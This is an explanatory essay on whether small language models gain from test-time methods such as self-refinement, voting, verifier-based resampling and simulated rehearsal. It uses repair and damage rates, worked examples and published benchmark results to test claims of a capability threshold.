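# Do small language models need a minimum level of reasoning and self-critique to benefit from test-time agentic methods?

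## What test-time agentic methods ask of a model

Test-time agentic methods use extra computation after a language model's training has ended. The model criticises, revises, simulates or selects among its own attempts before it commits to an answer or an action. Part of the appeal is financial. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, describe the hope that a cheap model with more computation might replace a stronger and more expensive one. Researchers disagree about whether weak models can benefit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARTIS*, conclude that the approach "requires a minimum level of reasoning and self-critique capability".

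Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, is connected to a flight-booking system. By current standards it is a small language model, a term for models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer. A customer asks for the cheapest direct flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 14 March, with one checked bag, for no more than £150 total. The search returns three fares. Flight A costs £95 with a bag but changes in Madrid. Flight B is direct and costs £118, plus £40 for the bag. Flight C is direct and costs £129, bag included. The right choice is C, but the model picks B because it compared the ticket prices and left out the bag fee.

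The operator can let the model try again, tell it to criticise its choice, or have it rehearse the booking before paying. Each option uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by the token. Researchers report the benefit in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 25% of bookings done correctly is a gain of 5 points. Whether a method helps depends on what it requires the model to do, which varies a good deal between methods.

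### Revising an answer

In self-refinement a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop with one model in three roles. The generator writes the first answer, the critic comments on it, and the refiner revises it in the light of the comment. Write M for the model, x for the customer's request, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the prompts that assign the roles. Then:

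- first answer: y₀ = M(p₁, x)
- criticism: f₀ = M(p₂, x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(p₃, x, y₀, f₀)

The critic then reads y₁, and the loop continues until it reaches a set number of rounds or the criticism contains a signal to stop. For later revisions, the model also reads all the earlier answers and criticisms so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. M is the same model in every line, and apart from the wording of the prompts, the loop contains only text that M wrote.

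A useful criticism of the booking would be "The bag fee takes flight B to £158, which is over the limit. Choose a direct fare that includes the bag." Madaan and colleagues want feedback to be "actionable", meaning that it proposes a concrete change, and "specific", meaning that it points to the words to change. "Check the booking against the customer's requirements" is sound advice but does neither.

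Writing a useful critique and acting on it takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates detecting an error (judging whether a solution is right), localizing it (naming the step where the first mistake occurs) and correcting it (producing a solution with the right answer). The 8-billion-parameter model might detect that something is wrong with flight B but blame the departure time. Or it might find the missing bag fee but then switch to flight A, which is cheap enough but not direct. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) scores localization separately by comparing the step a model names with the step that reference judges name. It matters whether the model names a step too early or too late, because naming one too late leaves the faulty step in the part of the reasoning that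 the model trusts.

Revision also requires a model to leave right answers alone. If the model had chosen flight C at the start, it would still have been asked to criticize its choice, and a critic that always finds a fault would have spoiled a good booking. Over many bookings, the outcome therefore depends on the repair rate, which is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, and the damage rate, which is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong.

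The model also has to meet a more basic requirement, which is to follow three different prompts and keep its roles apart. Much of that ability comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and suitable replies. Madaan and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that the model must be good enough at following instructions, or at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

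*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model retry the whole task with written notes on its past failures. The model makes a complete attempt, and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, the experimenters' program resets the environment, and the model starts over with the note in its prompt. The memory usually holds one to three notes, because a model can read only so much text at once. After the Lisbon failure, the model might write, "I compared ticket prices without the bag. Next time I will add the bag fee to every fare first."

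If the evaluator reports a failure, the model no longer has to detect the error, but it still has to locate it. In a long task that can be harder, because a bare "failed" after a dozen steps doesn't show which step was wrong. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.) The model must then turn its diagnosis into advice and follow that advice on the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues tried several kinds of evaluator. One compared answers with the known right answer. Another, for household tasks, was a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or had taken more than thirty actions. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, and in some runs a language model judged the attempt. With these last two evaluators, the model again has to detect the error itself.

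Reflexion also requires an environment that can be reset. A booking system with a test mode would work, but an agent that buys a non-refundable ticket on a live system cannot undo the purchase and try again.

### Choosing among several answers

An operator can instead collect several answers without revising any of them. In best-of-N, the model produces N answers to the same request, with some randomness so that they differ, and a model or verifier chooses one. In self-selection, the model that wrote the answers also chooses among them, either by reading them all together and naming one or by scoring each separately. Zeng and colleagues compare their own method with a scoring version, in which the model scores each proposed action from 1 to 10, a program adds up the scores of identical proposals, and the agent carries out the proposal with the highest total.

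Self-selection does not require the model to locate an error or repair it. It does require the model to tell a better answer from a worse one, and it cannot return an answer that no attempt contained. Yang and colleagues express this as a product. Let O be the event that at least one candidate is right, and S the event that the submitted one is right. Then

P(S) = P(O) × P(S | O).

A weak model can fall short on either factor. It may never propose flight C, or it may propose C and then choose B. The second failure can leave the operator worse off than a single attempt would have, if that attempt had proposed C.

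Reading many candidates side by side also requires a long prompt. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* that, according to earlier research, the order of the candidates can sway the choice and models misjudge which answers are correct. They therefore ask the model which candidate agrees best with the rest, arguing that agreement is easier to assess than quality.

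Majority voting, also called self-consistency, does not need a model to judge the answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) have a model reason through the same problem several times. A simple program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one. The model therefore does not have to notice, locate or fix errors, and voting uses no tokens beyond those in the attempts.

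Wang and colleagues assume that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. Voting relies on this pattern, but forgetting the bag leads to the same wrong answer each time. If the model forgets it in six attempts out of ten, flight B will usually win, and more votes make that more likely. For voting to work, the right answer has to appear more often than any single wrong one, though not necessarily in most of the attempts.

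Voting also needs answers that a program can count. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. A program can count votes for a flight number but not for a complete booking, with its searches, seat choice, payment and message to the customer, because two good bookings will hardly ever match word for word. Chen and colleagues describe a form of voting for computer programs that runs every candidate on the same inputs and counts matching outputs. The travel operator could stop each attempt at a flight number, take the vote, and book once. Yang and colleagues use a similar approach for agents whose actions change their environment. The model drafts several plans, selects one, and carries out only that plan.

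### Rehearsing before acting

Simulation means predicting what an action would return before taking it. In ARTIS, a method by Zeng and colleagues, the agent first rehearses the task with a simulator, a language model that predicts the real tool's reply to each proposed action, including error messages. After each rehearsal, the agent judges whether it succeeded and, if not, suggests an improvement. Rehearsals can run in sequence, with the agent seeing the earlier ones, or independently in parallel. The agent then condenses them all into a single recommendation and executes the task once in the real environment.

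This is the most demanding of the methods because it requires most of what self-refinement does, plus the ability to predict an environment. Suppose the agent rehearses booking flight B with a bag. A faithful simulator would return a total of £158, revealing the mistake. But if the 8-billion-parameter model simulates the booking system, the same oversight that led it to flight B may lead it to write "Confirmed, £118", and the rehearsal would make the wrong choice look correct. Zeng and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator, because most actions are harmless and an agent needs to foresee the rare failures.

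Rehearsing in sequence also lengthens the prompt with every attempt. Parallel rehearsal keeps each attempt short, but the attempts may be very similar, and the agent must still process all of them when it writes its summary.

A perfect simulator is an experimental control that separates prediction from the agent's other tasks. It runs trial actions in a copy of the real environment, so their results are always correct. The agent no longer has to predict anything, but it still has to interpret the results, judge its attempts and use what it learned.

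### Where the feedback comes from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model has no outside information about whether its first answer was right. External feedback can come from a person, a tool, retrieved text, or another model. Basic self-refinement is intrinsic. Reflexion uses external feedback when the environment reports success or failure, but it is intrinsic when the model evaluates its own work. A perfect simulator provides the best possible external feedback, while an agent that imagines its tools' replies still relies only on its own model.

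Huang and colleagues ask why, in the intrinsic case, a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. One possible reason is that checking is sometimes easier than solving. For example, adding £40 to £118 and comparing the sum with £150 is simpler than keeping every condition in mind while searching. But a critic that shares the generator's blind spots will approve the generator's mistakes, a basic difficulty that Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. Reflection also cannot supply missing facts, so if the bag fee is on a page that the model never opened, rereading its answer will not reveal the fee.

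The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments that use oracle labels, meaning that they stop the revision loop as soon as the answer matches an answer key. Because the loop stops at any right answer, these experiments don't test whether the model can leave a right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues object to this practice because anyone who already has the answer key has little reason to ask the model.

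### Three meanings of "a minimum level"

A threshold is a level of some ability below which a method gives no gain or does harm. Gains that shrink as models get weaker but stay above zero would be evidence against a threshold. If a threshold exists, it matters which property of the model it applies to, and the literature is imprecise about this. Shinn and colleagues call the ability to specify self-corrections "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models", which does not separate strength from size.

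If the minimum level is a matter of size, it is a parameter count below which the method does not help. A model below that count that reliably gains from the method would refute the claim, but a larger model that fails to gain would not, because the claim is only that the minimum is necessary. If only one of two models with equal parameter counts benefits, or if a model begins to benefit after further training that adds no parameters, then parameter count is at best a rough proxy for something else.

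That something else may be a particular skill, such as noticing errors or predicting what a tool will return. Testing this claim requires measuring the skill separately from the method's gain, or the claim only restates the result. Models that score badly on the skill but still gain would be evidence against it, as would an experiment in which supplying the skill from outside brings no improvement. For example, if an excellent critic tells the 8-billion-parameter model about the bag fee and the model still books flight B, poor criticism cannot have been the only obstacle. A low score also may not mean that the model lacks the skill. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes many failures of self-correction to an ability that the model has but does not activate.

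The minimum may also depend on the difficulty of the task, so that revision helps a model book a one-way flight but hurts the same model when it plans a tour of six cities. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, in which the value of revision depends on what a second look can do in a given task, for instance whether the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. The model must still be capable enough at the task to begin with. An experiment could test this idea by holding each model fixed and varying the difficulty. The results would count against it if a model gained nothing even on tasks it already gets right fairly often, or if the same models failed to benefit on easy and hard tasks alike. The easy tasks must leave some errors to repair, since a model that already books every one-way flight correctly cannot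 gain from revision.

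## When revising an answer pays: repair rate and damage rate

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer. Write a for the share of first answers that are right, r for the repair rate and d for the damage rate. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, and revision corrects a share r of them, which adds (1 − a)·r to the accuracy. Revision also spoils a share d of the right answers, which takes away a·d. The net gain is

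G = (1 − a)·r − a·d.

An answer that is right both times, or wrong both times, leaves the score alone, so no other terms are needed. Setting G to zero gives the break-even condition:

r / d = a / (1 − a).

Revision raises accuracy when r/d is above this value and lowers it when r/d is below. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any model, prompt and task, however the model revises. Several groups have arrived at it independently. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to audit revision, and notes that Liu and Meng had independently defined them as an error correction rate and an error introduction rate.

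### Low accuracy alone does not create a threshold

Take two invented models, each answering 100 questions and revising every answer.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 40 | 80 |
| Repair rate r | 10% | 30% |
| Damage rate d | 25% | 2.5% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 6 | 6 |
| Right answers damaged | 10 | 2 |
| Right after revision | 36 | 84 |
| r/d achieved | 0.4 | 12 |
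| r/d needed to break even | 0.67 | 4 |

Revision lowers the weak model's score by 4 points and raises the strong model's by 4. The difference comes from their repair and damage rates, since the weak model's low accuracy makes it easier to break even. It has 60 wrong answers to repair and only 40 right ones to lose, so it can break even while damaging right answers at a higher rate than it repairs wrong ones. The strong model has to repair at four times the rate it damages to break even. If the weak model had the strong model's rates, it would repair 18 answers and damage 1, for a gain of 17 points. The strong model would lose 18 points with the weak model's rates, repairing 2 answers and damaging 20.

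Suppose the model ignores its first answer and solves the question again with the same accuracy. If the questions are equally difficult, r equals a and d equals 1 − a, which is exactly the break-even ratio. The weak model would repair 24 answers and damage 24. Revising with no insight into the first answer therefore leaves accuracy unchanged. If the weak model loses 4 points by revising, it does worse than it would by starting over.

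Pressing a model to change its answer can lower its accuracy, because changing a right answer nearly always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer often produces another wrong answer.

Both rates also depend on two separate skills, the critic's and the refiner's. A repair rate of 10% could come from a critic that notices half of the errors and a refiner that fixes a fifth of those, or from a critic that notices a fifth and a refiner that fixes half. The damage rate depends on how often the critic flags correct answers and how often the refiner then makes them wrong. If weak models fail to benefit from revision, the reason is weakness in these skills, but a low score on the first attempt is not enough to show that a model lacks them.

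### Repeated revision

Further rounds follow from the same two rates if the rates stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work this out. In the notation used here, accuracy after t rounds is

A_t = A* − (1 − r − d)^t · (A* − a), where A* = r / (r + d).

With repeated revision, accuracy approaches A* wherever it starts. A* is 92% for the strong model and 29% for the weak one, so the weak model's accuracy falls from 40% to 36%, then to 33%, and keeps falling toward 29%. The gain from the first round equals (r + d)·(A* − a), where r is the repair rate, d is the damage rate, and a is the starting accuracy. On this theory, a model that loses accuracy in the first round will therefore not recover it through further rounds.

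Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimated repair and damage rates from one round for eight models, five of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The curves they predicted from these rates closely matched the results of five actual rounds. Their procedure asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer, so constant rates are more plausible there than in a loop that keeps the whole history. But the errors that survive several rounds are likely to be the hardest to repair. Li found that GPT-3.5 and Claude kept correcting errors through the third round, while DeepSeek stopped improving after the first, which would not happen if its repair rate were constant.

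### Revising only when confidence is low

A model that damages too many right answers could revise only its low-confidence answers, a method called selective revision or confidence gating. The confidence measure can be, for example, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or a score from 0 to 100 that it generates when prompted. A program triggers revision when this measure falls below a cut-off.

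Let T be the true trigger rate, the share of wrong answers that the gate sends for revision, and F the false trigger rate, the share of right answers that it sends. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give the net gain as

G = (1 − a)·T·r − a·F·d,

where r and d now apply to the answers that the gate sends for revision. Revising everything is the special case in which T and F are both 1. If r and d stay roughly the same as the cut-off moves, gating pays when

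T / F > λ, with λ = a·d / ((1 − a)·r).

The strong model has λ = 0.33, so revision helps it even without a gate. The weak model has λ = 1.67, so it needs a gate that flags wrong answers at more than 1.67 times the rate it flags right ones. A gate that flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones would be enough. Out of 100 questions, it would send 36 wrong answers and 8 right ones for revision. On average, revision would repair 3.6 and damage 2, for a gain of 1.6 points, compared with a loss of 4 without the gate.

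The required ratio can be much higher. With a = 0.70, r = 0.40 and d = 0.90, λ is 5.25. (The paper prints a lower figure, which does not follow from its formula.) Revising every answer would then repair 12 in 100 and damage 63. Chen, Qu and Wang note that a high damage rate is normal for open-ended questions, because changing a right answer almost always makes it wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random new pick is right a quarter of the time, so d is at most about 0.75.

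The usual measure of a confidence signal is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Here the positive examples are wrong answers and the score is doubt. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The curve plots T against F at every cut-off, and break-even is a straight line from the origin with slope λ. Gating improves accuracy wherever the curve lies above this line.

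On the standard bell-curve model of confidence scores, any AUROC above 0.5 allows some gain, because the gate can be set to trigger only on the few most doubtful answers. But at that setting it triggers so rarely that the gain is close to nothing. Chen, Qu and Wang therefore require a gain of at least 1 point and solve for the lowest AUROC that can deliver it, which is the calibration floor. In one of their test cases, with a = 0.74, r = 0.28 and d = 0.96, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could gain at most 0.26 points, so it fell below the floor.

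For the hypothetical weak model, the minimum is about 0.72 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The strong model has no minimum to meet, because it already gains 4 points by revising every answer.

The calibration floor is thus a true threshold on the quality of a confidence signal, for given values of a, r and d. It is not a parameter count, although the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters in the same study all fell below it. The repair rate also limits the gain, however good the signal is. A perfect gate gains (1 − a)·r, which is 6 points for the weak model. If that model's repair rate were under 1.7%, even a perfect gate would gain less than a point, and the operator would do better to look for another method.

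### Sampling until a verifier accepts

Instead of revising an answer, an operator can sample new ones until a verifier accepts one. For programs, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why this stops helping when the verifier is imperfect. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes without raising the chance that a passing answer is correct.

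Suppose the verifier accepts a share v of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. The chance that it accepts any one candidate is s = a·v + (1 − a)·w. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with a right answer after up to N draws as

P_N = (a·v / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor climbs towards 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it stays fixed.

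With a verifier that accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, the weak model's accuracy is 40% with one attempt, 59% with two and 75% with five, and it can never exceed 77%. The strong model reaches 80% in a single attempt, so the weak model cannot match it with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues state that, in general, a weak model cannot catch up if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weak model's accuracy among the answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepted fewer than one in six wrong answers, the weak model's limit would rise above 80%, and it could overtake the strong model with enough attempts.

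The 77% limit is still a large improvement on 40%. To explain why extra draws can do harm, Stroebl and colleagues add a penalty for submitting a wrong answer and let tasks differ in difficulty. They illustrate this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a set of programming tasks called HumanEval. In their simplified setup, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them in 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them in 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones.

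A rejection is then evidence that the task is hard. With these values, the probability of a hard task rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. The third attempt has a 15% chance of producing a right program that passes the tests and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the operator should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In the paper's experiments with actual samples from four models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good.

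Stroebl and colleagues assume that all models share one verifier and that it never rejects a right answer. Their evidence comes from programming tasks with human-written tests. Iyengar allows the verifier to reject right answers, and these rejections matter most when there are few attempts. For one software-engineering agent, submitting only the fixes that a verifier approved lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had only one attempt per task.

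Iyengar's formula still assumes that attempts at the same question are independent and that the final answer is picked at random from the accepted ones. It also has to be calculated for each question and then averaged, because applying it to the average success rate can be badly misleading. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

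Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Iyengar later measured the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests, and found that it rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because weaker models write many more wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, for example, 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, against 5% of GPT-4o's. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar found that adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the effect of strength. This adjustment isn't possible with unit tests that only pass or fail a program.

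Asking the verifier several times and taking the majority judgement does not reliably improve accuracy. It lowers the limit on accuracy whenever it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to that of right ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges of answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, going from one judgement to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally larger increase for wrong answers. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accuracy improved.

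*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2026) proves that the accuracy of both best-of-N and sampling until the verifier accepts an answer depends on the verifier's full curve of true against false acceptances. The two methods converge to the same accuracy with unlimited computation, but a short trial with a few samples generally cannot predict either method's accuracy with many.

### Checking better than answering

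A weak model without an outside verifier has to check its own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure whether it can. They sample many answers to each question, have a model judge them, and keep those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. If the weak model checked answers as well as the verifier above, the gap would be 77 − 40 = 37 points.

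For a question with both right and wrong candidates, a simple accept-or-reject check produces a positive gap exactly when v is larger than w, meaning the check is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. This holds however low the model's accuracy is.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. For example, a rise from 40% to 77% is about 62% of the possible improvement. They measured both gaps across seven families of base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

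On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The trend appeared with some ways of checking, such as having the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training computation. The absolute gap did not follow the pattern. For Qwen-2 models scored from 1 to 10, with 8 as the pass mark, the results were:

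| Parameters | First-answer accuracy | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The model with 1.5 billion parameters gained the most points. Larger models removed a bigger share of their errors, but they had fewer to remove. The gain in points measures how many more questions a method gets right, and above the smallest size, the results give no reason to expect a bigger gain from a larger model.

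Song and colleagues report a threshold at the smallest size. They write that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have no positive gap under nearly all ways of checking, and infer that self-improvement requires "a minimal level of instruction following and reasoning capabilities". Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has a negative gap in six of eight combinations of checking method and pass mark. Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B each have a positive gap in seven, and Llama-2 7B's eighth is zero. Many of these positive gaps are under 1 point and could be noise, but a gradual decline would also produce small gaps, so they are weak evidence for a cut-off.

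On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, had a substantial gap, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while that of the smaller Qwen-2 models changed by no more than 0.1 points. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen mathematical checking during training but not Sudoku checking, though they describe this explanation as mostly after the fact. The smaller models also solved at most about 2% of the puzzles, so there were very few right answers for the checker to find. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every size, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. Both results fit a minimum that varies by task better than a single minimum for all tasks.

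Song and colleagues found that the trend disappeared in two of three model families trained to follow instructions, and later work limits it further. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks. It compared the accuracy of accepted answers with the accuracy of all answers, pooling the questions. Pooling can overstate the skill of a verifier that only recognises easy questions, but the measure predicted the actual gains from resampling well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

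Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own work. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, newer families trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing from it, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. A small gain can therefore mean either that a model cannot check its work or that it has already checked it. The newer models were more useful when checking solutions from other families, whose mistakes they were less likely to share.

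*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless argues for a capability threshold and links its results to those of Song and colleagues. It studies models that train on their own checked or revised answers. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters did not improve through revision, and smaller models often turned right answers into wrong ones, so their damage rate was high. The paper also notes that models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved in other studies, and suggests that the outcome may depend heavily on the task or the model family.

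### Why the rates have to be measured

Formal analysis can turn values of r, d, v and w into a prediction, but it can't supply those values for a real model, and an operator can't infer them from the model's size or accuracy. Li found that a weaker model was better at repairing its errors than a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix these by redoing the calculation, but a mistake in setting up the problem requires a different approach. If this explanation is right, the repair rate can fall as accuracy rises, and multiplying a benchmark score by a guessed repair rate will give a misleading result.

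Measuring repair and damage rates requires many questions with known answers. With 100 questions, the gap between the weak model's 6 repairs and 10 damaged answers could easily be chance, because only 16 answers changed between right and wrong. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, a gap between 60 repairs and 100 damaged answers would be hard to explain by chance. The result would still apply only to the prompt and kind of task tested, since a critic told to find a fault may have a very different damage rate from one told to check whether there is a fault.

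## Tool-using agents: the experiments behind the threshold claim

Zeng and colleagues based their claim about a minimum level of reasoning and self-critique on tests of ARTIS, which they published in February 2026. They tested eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On the main set of 200 tasks, five models solved more with ARTIS and three solved fewer. The evidence for the claim comes from those three models, two of which solved only three and five fewer tasks.

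### How ARTIS works

An ARTIS agent rehearses a task with simulated tool replies and then performs it once for real. Under separate prompts, the agent's own model also marks each whole rehearsal as correct or incorrect and writes the final recommendation. For the recommendation, it is instructed to be conservative and to prefer actions that worked in simulation. Most tests ran up to five rehearsals in sequence, which gave better overall scores than running them in parallel.

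The agent's model therefore does everything except predict the tools' replies. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to predict them, using about 50,000 tool calls and the real tools' replies. Most calls succeed, so an ordinary sample would contain few errors. To collect more errors, they had five models of varying strength attempt tasks, and they asked language models to write calls that would trigger the rarest failures. During training, they gave more weight to outcomes that were rarer for a given tool.

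This set-up favours the simulator because its training tools included those of BFCL, one of the two test benchmarks, and its prompt contains the starting state of the environment. Rehearsals would probably be less accurate for a booking system that the simulator was not trained on and whose database it cannot read.

### The two benchmarks

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models call software functions. Zeng and colleagues used the multi-turn part of its third version, in which the user makes a series of requests and the agent's calls change the state of the environment. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), this part has 800 tasks in four categories of 200. The base category supplies all the information the agent needs. Of the other three, one withholds a parameter, one withholds a function, and one places the task in a long context.

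Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) built *ACEBench*, another test of tool use, to cover realistic conversations over several turns, which they found lacking in earlier benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues used its multi-step agent tasks, which need no simulated user, for their main tests. There are only 20 of these tasks, according to *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The success rates that Zeng and colleagues report are consistent with this, since they are all multiples of 5%. ACEBench also has a process score, which gives partial credit for the share of the expected calls that the agent makes.

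### True and imagined replies

Before building the full system, Zeng and colleagues tested a simpler loop with Qwen3-8B on the BFCL base tasks. The agent rehearsed its actions, judged the rehearsal and revised the actions until it found no more errors or ran out of attempts. With a perfect simulator, accuracy rose substantially as the agent was allowed more attempts. When Qwen3-8B simulated the tools' replies itself, accuracy was lower than when it acted without rehearsing, and allowing more attempts made little difference. Switching on the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, did not fix this.

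A poor simulator did less harm in the full pipeline. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the simulator, the agent solved 25.5% of the base tasks, against 21.0% for direct execution. The difference is nine tasks and could be chance, but the score no longer collapsed. In thinking mode, the untrained simulator gave slightly more accurate replies, yet the agent scored 21.0%, the same as direct execution. With the trained Llama simulator, the agent scored 29.5%, close to the 30.5% it achieved with a perfect simulator.

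Zeng and colleagues measured the simulator's accuracy by turning each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing it with the real reply. Of the untrained simulator's replies, 52.6% were at least 95% similar to the real ones, compared with 95.4% of the trained simulator's. This measure can miss differences that matter to an agent, which is one reason to look at task results as well. For example, "Confirmed, £118" and "Confirmed, £158" would probably count as very similar.

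Zeng and colleagues call simulation that emphasises failures essential for consistent gains, but the difference in their task results is too small to establish that. With an ordinarily trained simulator, the score was 27.0%, five tasks fewer than with the simulator trained on extra failure examples.

### Results for eight models

Each score below is the percentage of the 200 BFCL base tasks that the model solved. Sequential revision is a comparison method that doesn't use a simulator. At each step, the model proposes a call, criticises and scores it, and then uses the criticism to propose another. A program then executes the call with the highest total score.

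| Model | Direct | Sequential revision | ARTIS | Perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.5 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.5 | 35.5 | 41.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.5 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 35.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 20.0 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |

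With 200 tasks, chance alone can move these scores by several points. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 20% and n = 200, that is 2.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 4 points, so we can be fairly confident it is real only if it is at least about 8 points. For scores near 10%, about 6 points is enough. The next table applies this test to every drop.

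| Model and method | Tasks solved: direct, then with the method | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, sequential revision | 22, 7 | −7.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, sequential revision | 33, 22 | −5.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARTIS | 22, 12 | −5.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, perfect simulator | 22, 13 | −4.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B, sequential revision | 40, 33 | −3.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama3.3-70B, ARTIS | 40, 35 | −2.5 | 3.9 |
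| Qwen3-4B, ARTIS | 33, 30 | −1.5 | 3.6 |

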